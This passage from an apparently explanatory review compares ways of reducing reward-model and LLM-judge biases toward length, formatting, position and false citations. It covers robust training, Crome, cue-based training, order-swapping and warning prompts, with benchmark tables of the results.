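Accuracy fell slightly on ordinary chat and rose by 14 points on Chat Hard. This pattern would be expected if cues had slightly raised the original chat score. But Chat Hard consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, and many of LLMBar's wrong answers respond to a slightly different instruction. The new training pairs teach the model to reject the same kind of answer, so part of the gain may come from training on similar examples.

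Like the earlier test with random prompts, the new pairs do not force the model to ignore a cue when both responses fit the prompt.

The answers the robust model selected are better evidence that its preferences changed. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the robust model's picks averaged 1,770 characters and the standard model's 2,992. The shorter answers still had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval, 63.0% against 57.6%, even though AlpacaEval's judge favours longer answers. With length control, the win rates were 62.8% and 40.5%, so in this case the length cue had been making the selection worse.

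Chatbots trained by DPO showed the same pattern more weakly. Their ordinary win rate rose from 41.1% to 43.3%, and their length-controlled rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. ODIN, which Liu and colleagues retrained for comparison, reached a length-controlled rate of 48.3% but lowered the ordinary rate to 37.1%. Leaving out the tie pairs made little difference.

Liu and colleagues also planted a cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. They then added the phrase to some candidate answers at random. The robust model chose answers with the phrase less often than the standard model did.

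In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to six reward models, using a different training set. Chat Hard accuracy rose by 7 to 13 points in all six, accuracy on ordinary chat changed by at most 1.3 points, and reasoning improved in five. The method therefore does not consistently cause the loss on reasoning seen earlier.

Their own method, Crome, has a language model identify what makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrite answers to be better or worse in that one respect. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also learns to call a tie when both answers appear under an unrelated question. In one set of experiments, they compared the methods on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which changes the text in ways that should not affect the verdict:

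| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| Robust | 82.5 | 64.7 | 17.9 |
| Crome | 85.2 | 67.9 | 17.3 |

Robust training improved results more on the altered text than on the original, which suggests that it made the models less dependent on surface features. Crome improved results further, by about the same amount on both tests, so this gain may come mainly from better judgement of quality. Its largest gains over robust training were in safety, but it did worse than robust training on Chat Hard in three of the six models.

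### Training on wrong answers that contain the cue

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, train evaluators using wrong answers that GPT-4o writes to emphasise a cue, such as length, confidence or citations. The evaluator learns to score the right answer above these. They measure accuracy on ordinary preference pairs, then again after adding a cue, which in their examples goes on the worse response.

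| Reward model | Training | Original pairs | Cue added | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 77.0 | 56.9 | 60.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | With cues | 75.5 | 80.5 | 58.3 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 79.8 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With cues | 77.2 | 83.7 | 56.6 | 70.1 |

A reward model that ignored the cue would be equally accurate with and without it. After this training, both models did better when the worse response had the cue. Adding the cue corrected about 58% of Qwen's original mistakes, compared with 24% under standard training. The simplest explanation is that the models learned to treat the cue as a sign of a bad answer, since the added training examples contained it only in wrong answers. If so, they would also mark down good answers that are long or contain citations. The smaller gains on RM-Bench, which includes style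 features in both better and worse responses, are a better guide to the real improvement.

Training an LLM judge based on Qwen2.5 7B with one cue pair for every four ordinary pairs cut the share of correct verdicts that an added cue overturned from 20.7% to 10.8%. Using equal numbers of each brought no further reduction, and accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 59.3% to 56.5%.

### Judging in both orders

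The most common remedy for LLM judges needs no training. The judge compares the two responses in both orders, and the developer averages the results or declares a tie if they conflict.

Suppose the judge's log-odds of choosing response X are *c* + *p* when X comes first and *c* − *p* when it comes second, where *p* is its preference for the first position. Averaging the two gives *c*, so the position preference cancels. But *c* still includes everything else that influences the judge, such as length and formatting as well as correctness. If the judge's choice depends only on position, *c* is zero and the result is always a tie, which has no position bias but gives no information about quality.

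In the earlier example of 100 pairs, counting the 38 reversals as ties worth half credit leaves the judge's accuracy at 73%. This shows the developer which verdicts to distrust but doesn't make the judge any better at evaluating the responses.

### Nine strategies compared

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested nine strategies on five judges: a plain prompt, judging in both orders, a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning, a reference answer, repeated runs of one model, a panel of different models, and two combinations. It also measured four biases: position, length, formatting and self-preference. The table shows percentage agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench and with the correct answers on LLMBar. "Combined" means a rubric and step-by-step reasoning in both orders.

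| Judge | Test | Plain | Both orders | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MT-Bench | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| | LLMBar | 83.5 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | MT-Bench | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| | LLMBar | 74.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| | LLMBar | 73.4 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
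| Llama 3.3 70B | MT-Bench | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| | LLMBar | 66.5 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MT-Bench | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| | LLMBar | 80.0 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

Judging in both orders raised every judge's score on MT-Bench and lowered every judge's score on LLMBar. Ties explain much of the difference. People declared a tie on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, but with the plain prompt, four of the five judges did so on only 3% or 4%. Counting a verdict that reversed with the order as a tie moved these four judges closer to the human rate. LLMBar has no ties, so every reversal became an error. The change in score is therefore weak evidence of whether the judges read the answers more carefully.

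Step-by-step reasoning was the safest strategy, since it lowered no judge's score on either test. In 2023, however, it made GPT-4 worse at judging LLMBar's adversarial pairs. Claude gained most, but some of its gain may come from declaring fewer ties, because reasoning reduced its tie rate on MT-Bench from 24% to 4%. On MT-Bench, the combined strategy significantly improved Claude's and Gemini Flash's scores in both of Soumik's analyses after correction for multiple comparisons. No strategy significantly helped Gemini Pro or GPT-4o there.

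Reasoning also appears to have made the judges favor Markdown less but padded answers more. When the same content appeared with and without Markdown, Claude's net preference for Markdown (the share of verdicts for it minus the share against) fell from 0.68 to 0.49 with reasoning, and Gemini Pro's fell from 0.76 to 0.60. But GPT-4o's net preference for padded answers rose from −0.04 to 0.26, and Claude's rose from −0.12 to 0.06. The padding test had only 50 pairs, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. Judging each pair in both orders changed the Markdown preference by at most 0.06, as expected, because that method only cancels position bias.

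### Warning the judge

Developers can also name the bias in the prompt. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three approaches on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. The judge either received a warning beforehand, criticised and reconsidered its own verdict, or received criticism from a separate model trained to detect four kinds of bias.

The table shows some results in percent. The position figures measure how often the verdict stayed the same when the order changed, and the others measure accuracy.

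| Bias | Judge | Plain | Warning | Self-criticism | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False citations | Claude | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
| False citations | Gemma | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Length | Gemma | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 | 89.4 |
| Formatting | Gemma | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 88.6 |
| Position | Gemma | 83.7 | 86.4 | 87.8 | 60.4 |

Warnings worked best against false citations but slightly lowered accuracy on the formatting test for all three judges. Self-criticism improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The detector lowered accuracy in five of nine cases involving biases it had not learned. It also made all three judges less consistent about position, even though it had learned that bias.

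When Claude criticised its own verdicts, it often recognised that a citation was invented and the claim false, but still declared the verdict unbiased. It corrected only 28 of its 106 errors this way, compared with 62 when it was given a warning.

The main result also understates how much naming the bias matters. On the length test, Claude's accuracy rose by 4.6 points when the prompt named length, but by only 0.8 when the prompt told it to look for "any systematic bias". On position and emotional tone, the general instruction worked as well as naming the bias.

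In the tests for citations, confidence and formatting, Yin and colleagues added the cue to the wrong answer and removed it from the right one. A judge warned about citations could therefore improve by distrusting every answer that has one, including good answers.
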